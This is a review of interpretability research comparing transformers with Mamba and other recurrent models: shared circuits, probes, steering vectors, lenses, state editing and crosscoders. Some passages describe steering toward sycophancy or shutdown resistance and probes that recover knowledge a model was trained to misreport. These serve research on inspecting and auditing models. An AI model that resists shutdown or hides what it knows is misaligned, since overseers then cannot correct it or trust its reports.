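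Bick, Xing and Gu (2025), in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models*, argue that the two architectures share a mechanism. They studied pretrained models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that models must answer with a letter. They found a two-stage mechanism in Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer. A "gather" head condenses each answer option into the option's last token, and an "aggregate" head in a later layer reads those tokens and picks out the correct one. In a pruned version of Llama, disabling either head cut accuracy from 66% to about 25%, the same as guessing.

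To test for the same mechanism in state space models, Bick and colleagues pruned each model and kept only the candidate heads in its last two layers. They then restricted the gather heads to tokens within one option, and the aggregate heads to the options' last tokens. These restrictions did not reduce accuracy in Llama, in Falcon-Mamba-7B or in Llamba-8B, a Mamba-2 model. But the state space models needed more aggregate heads. The pruned Llama kept 98% of its score with one, while Llamba needed two to keep 95% and Falcon-Mamba needed four to keep 86%. Bick and colleagues attribute this to smoother attention-like patterns, which spread over neighbouring tokens instead of isolating the right one. Llamba learned by imitating Llama and could have inherited the mechanism, so Falcon-Mamba is better evidence that a state space model develops it independently.

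Bick and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the choice of models and tasks. Arora's models had at most three layers and learned only artificial tasks, so their mechanisms may not generalise to language models. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They suggest that the two-layer method they saw on Associative Treecall may explain what Bick's team found, because natural text also contains associations between non-adjacent words.

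Model size is probably not the whole explanation, since Wang's experiments show that Mamba-130M, a pretrained language model with 24 layers, joins A and B and stores them within layer 17. The distance between the pieces of information seems to matter more. In Bick's example, the answer option "A. WPA" takes up five tokens including the final line break, so a four-token convolution window ending at the line break cannot reach the letter, though it can cover an adjacent pair. Mamba may therefore use its convolution for short associations and several layers for longer ones, although none of these studies tested both in the same pretrained model.

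Transformers and Mamba use "the same algorithm" in the sense that both link two pieces of information and later use one to find the other. They differ in which components do this, how many layers they need and where they store the link. This is evidence for the weak form of the universality hypothesis.

### More than one circuit

Even a correctly identified circuit may not be the only one. Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, studied how Mamba handles boundary tokens, such as line breaks and the marker at the start of a text. Many parts of the model write especially strongly to the state at these tokens. In Mamba-2, channels are grouped into heads, and the channels in each head share the gate that controls this writing. Jiang and Zhang used two criteria to select the heads most involved.

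In the model with 2.7 billion parameters, the two sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Disabling either set worsened predictions near the start of a text, and disabling the second did at least as much damage as disabling the first. The shared heads could have been responsible for both effects, so Jiang and Zhang also disabled the unshared heads of each set separately. In every combination of model size and prediction task, disabling the unshared heads of at least one set still had a clear effect. Using only one criterion would therefore identify heads that matter, but it would be wrong to call them the circuit.

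This result concerns boundary tokens, not induction, and the pattern did not appear in Pythia's attention heads or in the channels of the original Mamba, the version Wang's team studied. It is still a reason for caution about layer 17. Path patching shows that Mamba uses the layer 17 state on these sequences, but it does not rule out other routes that could have the same effect.

### Hybrid models divide the work

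In a hybrid model, either the attention layers or the recurrent layers can learn each part of the lookup. Bick and colleagues found that Zamba2-7B, which combines Mamba-2 with a few attention layers, relies on attention for the aggregate step. Disabling this step in nine attention heads reduced its MMLU score from 64% to 35%, while its score on knowledge tests stayed at 70%.

The recurrent layers also do more than summarize the earlier text. Zeng and colleagues gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B, an attention layer retrieves the entry, but the three recurrent layers before it determine which one. Zeng's team ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of those recurrent layers at the final token from the first run into the second. In 97–99% of cases, the model then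 answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the recurrent state of these layers worked equally well.

Further tests showed that these layers mainly affect the attention layer's query. When Zeng's team computed the query without them, attention focused much less on the right entry, but computing the keys without them made little difference. Accuracy on the main prompt format stayed at 100% when the team removed all three layers, because later attention layers still found the answer. Like the heads in Mamba-2, these layers can control the behaviour in the intact model without being necessary for it.

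Zeng and colleagues also moved these layers between Qwen3.5 and Granite, independently trained models with different recurrent designs. Removing the corresponding layers from a one-billion-parameter Granite model reduced its accuracy to 1%. Inserting layers from a small Qwen model raised it to 92%, with only linear maps added to translate between the two residual streams. The reverse swap reached 95%. A swap from a larger Granite model to Qwen3.5-9B worked less well, reaching 46%, compared with 75% for the intact model. The successful swaps are more direct evidence of a shared computation than matching activations, because one model could use the other's layers in place of its own. However, both models are hybrids, so the swaps don't show that a transformer and a pure Mamba model share this computation.

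## Which interpretability tools carry over

When Zeng's team moved layers between Qwen3.5 and Granite, they had to add linear maps between the two residual streams, although both models could use the same computation. A tool built for one model may likewise fail on another that works in a similar way.

How much the similarity between features matters depends on what researchers want to reuse. They can apply an existing method to Mamba from scratch, as Wang and colleagues did when they trained new SAEs. They can transfer something already built for a transformer, such as a probe or steering vector. Or they can adapt an attention-based method to work on a recurrent state. Similar features don't guarantee that any of these will work, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists transferability beyond transformers as an open problem.

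### Running the same methods on Mamba

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV. All three methods work on the residual stream, so they needed no redesign.

The first tool was steering, which adds a vector to a model's activations to shift its behaviour. Paulo and colleagues built their vectors from multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy or resisting shutdown. Each vector was the average activation for answers that showed the behaviour minus the average for answers that did not. For a fair comparison, they used Mamba-2.8B and a transformer of similar size, BTLM-3B, both pretrained on SlimPajama and fine-tuned on the same chat data. Steering changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and sycophancy barely changed in either. These figures come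 from the best layer for each behaviour, so the effect would probably be smaller if the layer were fixed in advance.

The tuned lens and the simpler logit lens both show what a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. The logit lens applies the model's output matrix directly to that layer's residual stream, while the tuned lens first applies a small map trained for that layer. In Mamba, as in transformers, the tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth. But in Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly return the current input token. Paulo and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's use of one matrix for both embedding and prediction, a design choice unrelated to recurrence.

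The third test measured whether a probe can find knowledge that a model does not express. Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes on easy Alice questions and used them to recover the correct answers to hard Bob questions. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random true case above a random false one, so 0.5 is chance. A probe based on the difference between class means reached 0.78 on Mamba and 0.75 on BTLM, and logistic regression reached 0.76 and 0.69. Another method appears to work better on Mamba, at 0.76 to 0.52, but BTLM's task-by-task results average 0.71, so the 0.52 is probably a copying error.

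The averages combine very different scores across tasks. The difference-of-means probe scored 0.98 on sentiment in Mamba but 0.49 on modular addition, and BTLM showed the same pattern. Neither model could do modular addition well even in the Alice prompts, so there was little knowledge for a probe to find.

Later work supports the idea that probes work on both architectures. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) limited how many dimensions a probe could use to decode facts such as a person's occupation. At each limit, probes on Mamba and Pythia were about equally accurate.

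Paulo and colleagues did not test methods for finding circuits. The induction experiments show that path patching works on Mamba, but researchers must first decide which of Mamba's components to patch.

*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) uses "steering" to mean making a model generally better at tasks, rather than pushing it towards a chosen behaviour. The method looks for a layer that restricts the flow of information, then multiplies selected activations there by 2 or 5. This raised performance by an average of 8.27% across seven SSMs and six benchmarks, without tuning for each benchmark. The intervention is less selective than the word "bottleneck" suggests, because in Mamba-130M the procedure selected 668 of 768 candidate subspaces.

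### Moving probes and steering vectors between models

There is no reason to expect a steering vector from Pythia-160M to work in Mamba-130M without conversion. The vector would fit, since both models have residual streams of 768 numbers, but a given position, such as the hundredth, need not mean the same thing in both.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* shows that direct copying fails badly even between Pythia-70M models that differ only in their random seed. In most layers, an SAE from one model reconstructed another's activations worse than predicting their mean would. After a single rotation, fitted to one batch of activations, the same SAE explained 85–99% of the variance. *Features of SAEs are universal* (McCann, 2026), a shorter account of the same work, adds that steering vectors copied between these models had the opposite of their intended effect. McCann recommends rotating the vectors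 first, but presents the resulting improvement as a prediction.

A rotation is probably not enough to align a transformer's activations with Mamba's. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz analysed about 500,000 token activations from each of several models. In the transformers, a single direction accounted for a disproportionate share of the variation, while Mamba's activations spread much more evenly. In Jamba2, a hybrid, that direction became more dominant after each attention layer and less dominant over the Mamba layers that followed, which suggests that attention causes the difference. A rotation turns the cloud of activations without changing its shape, so it cannot make Mamba's round cloud match the elongated cloud of a transformer such as Pythia. A general linear map can also stretch the cloud.

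The two architectures are much more alike in which tokens they place close together than in how they arrange tokens overall. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz compared the ten nearest neighbours of each of 10,000 tokens across the two models and found a high overlap at similar depths. This is encouraging for transfer between residual streams, but they did not examine Mamba's recurrent state.

In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) fitted such maps between Mamba-1.4B and four transformers of similar size. They ran 160 short texts through each model and averaged the final layer's activations over each text. For every pair of models, they fitted a linear map on 128 texts and tested it on the other 32, repeating this until every text had been tested. A mapped activation counted as correct if the closest activation in the other model came from the same text. Accuracy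 ranged from 0.70 to 0.97, compared with 0.031 by chance, and the most accurate map was between Mamba and the transformer SmolLM2.

The test texts were not used for fitting, so overfitting is unlikely to explain this accuracy. But 128 texts are very few for maps with up to four million parameters, and the task is fairly easy, since vocabulary and topic may be enough to tell one text from 31 others. Transferring a steering vector is a harder test because the vector must have the right effect on the model's output.

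Gabriel and colleagues also tried rotating all five models into a shared space. At the final layer this worked better than the separate linear maps, with an average accuracy of 0.91 on the same texts. In the middle layers its accuracy was only 0.26–0.40, while the linear maps reached 0.56–0.67. These averages include pairs of transformers, so the difference is not specific to Mamba. The lower accuracy in the middle layers still matters for steering, because Paulo and colleagues found that steering works best there.

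Studies that transfer probes and steering vectors have not tested transfer between transformers and Mamba. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, worked within the Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma-2 families, all of them transformers. They transferred an SAE from a small Pythia to a larger one and continued training it, which took 30–50% less computation than training one from scratch. Steering vectors that changed the language of a response transferred well for some languages and poorly for others.

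Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred directions between Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. Probes and steering vectors need different conversions. If $M_{A \to B}$ is the matrix that maps model A's activations to model B's, then

$$\delta_B = M_{A \to B}\, \delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B \to A}^{\top}\, w_A$$

where $\delta$ is a steering vector and $w$ a probe. The steering vector is a change in A's activations, so the map from A to B converts it directly. The probe assigns a score to A's activations. To use it on B, one has to map B's activations back to A and score them there, and the transposed matrix combines these two steps.

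Transferred probes reached 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probes. In 11 of 12 comparisons, steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did, but 9 of the 12 were inconclusive by the study's own criteria.

Neither study includes a pure SSM. But Qwen3.5 is a hybrid, so Sadeghi and Becker's results suggest that probes can transfer between a transformer and a mostly recurrent model. Pythia and Mamba would be a convenient pair for a direct test, since they share a tokenizer and training text.

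### Reading and editing the recurrent state

In a transformer, researchers can see how much each token attends to every earlier one. Mamba doesn't compute attention weights, but unrolling its state update gives weights that can serve as a substitute. "Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks" averages these weights into one matrix per layer.

This matrix is harder to interpret than an attention map. Its weights differ between channels, so averaging them can hide what individual channels do. And because of off-by-one storage, a large weight on one token may mean the model is retrieving the token before it.

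SAEs trained on the residual stream do not solve this problem, because the state can hold information not visible in the residual stream at the current token. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (Wang and Reid, 2026) demonstrates this with a Jacobian lens. (This is not the Wang who led the comparison of Pythia and Mamba.) The lens estimates how a small change in an activation would, on average, change the final residual stream, and uses this estimate to translate the activation into words. Wang and Reid fitted one lens to the residual stream and another to the recurrent state.

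One prompt is about what lies north of the US state with the Space Needle. In one layer of Mamba-2, the state lens ranks "Seattle" first from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, "Seattle" drops out of the top 100 in every layer at the tokens of "its northern border" and returns only at the last token.

Across six kinds of task, the state lens recovered such unstated concepts better than the residual lens in Mamba-2. On a scale from 0 to 1, the state lens scored 0.80 on arithmetic, against 0.46 for the residual lens, and 0.71 against 0.30 on correcting typos. Both lenses did poorly on poetry, at 0.10 and 0.03. The state does not hold every such concept, though. In a question about the emerald as a birthstone, "May" appeared in the residual stream but never reached the state lens's top 100. Combining the lenses gave the best score on five of the six tasks.

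Researchers can also steer a model through its state. Paulo and colleagues computed a state vector by contrasting instructions to use French with instructions to write in English. When they added this vector to RWKV's state once, just before the reply, the model told a story in French. In their multiple-choice tests, steering both the state and the residual stream had slightly more effect than steering either one alone, but less than the sum of their separate effects.

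Making a model mention a concept is easier than making it reason with that concept. When Wang and Reid edited Mamba-2's state and residual stream together, the chosen concept entered the model's top five predictions in 333 of 335 trials. On questions that required a further reasoning step from the edited concept, their edits to Mamba-3's state produced the intended answer in only 16 of 90 trials, and editing the residual stream as well reduced this to zero.

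Unlike these methods, *WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) breaks the state down into features, using an SAE built for the form in which recurrent layers store information. The main experiments use Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5. The layer's state is a matrix, and each token updates it by adding the product of a key vector and a value vector, $k_t v_t^{\top}$. Each WriteSAE feature is also a product of two vectors, $v_i w_i^{\top}$, so it has the same shape as this update. An ordinary SAE feature cannot replace the update because it is a single vector.

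To test the features, Young replaced one update in the state with the most active feature and let the model continue. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions in Qwen3.5-0.8B, this disturbed the model's predictions less than deleting the update did. The same was true at 88.1% of positions in Mamba-2-370M.

Doing better than deletion is an easy test to pass. In Qwen's layer 9, the median disturbance from inserting a feature was 37% of the median from deletion, but in layers 1 and 17 it was more than 70%. The replacement test also gave chance-level results in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5. Fewer than 1% of features closely matched one from a second training run, so these features depend even more on the random seed than those of ordinary SAEs.

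Young also used the method to choose what to write into the state during text generation. Writing it over three consecutive positions, at three times the usual strength, raised the share of continuations containing the chosen words from a third to all of them, even though the model had ranked those words as unlikely. The edits to generated text did not work in Mamba-2. Paulo and colleagues had already steered the state in such models in 2024, though Young believes the new work is the first reported case.

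### Finding features that only one model has

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once to find the features they don't share. Both models process the same text, and a single dictionary is trained to reconstruct the activations of both. Each feature has one decoder vector per model, and if one of these is close to zero, the feature belongs mainly to the other model.

Wang and colleagues could not identify any such feature from MPPC scores, and they warned that crosscoders have a similar weakness. If two models both represent a concept but respond most strongly to different examples of it, a crosscoder may report two separate features.

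Standard crosscoder training favours shared features because they can reduce the reconstruction error for both models at once, so a crosscoder may overlook features that only one model has. To address this, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model and prevents the other model from using it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested their new version of the crosscoder on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models. It recovered more of these 102 than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives. Some of the false positives were shared concepts that it assigned to one model, the kind of error Wang's team warned about. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because, in a safety audit, missing a feature is worse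 than checking one too many.

Two further comparisons paired Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. The crosscoders found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions in the Qwen and DeepSeek models, one for American exceptionalism in Llama, and one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text in GPT-OSS. Steering with these features changed the models' answers in the expected ways.

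All four models are transformers, so the "cross-architecture" differences in the title are smaller than the difference between attention and a recurrent state. The features probably reflect the models' training data and fine-tuning more than their design.

Researchers could train such a crosscoder on Pythia and Mamba, since it needs only pairs of activations. But they would have to choose in advance how much of the dictionary to reserve for each model, and training could fill that space even if neither model had any unique features. Training another crosscoder on two Pythia models trained with different seeds would show how many apparently unique features arise without any change in architecture.
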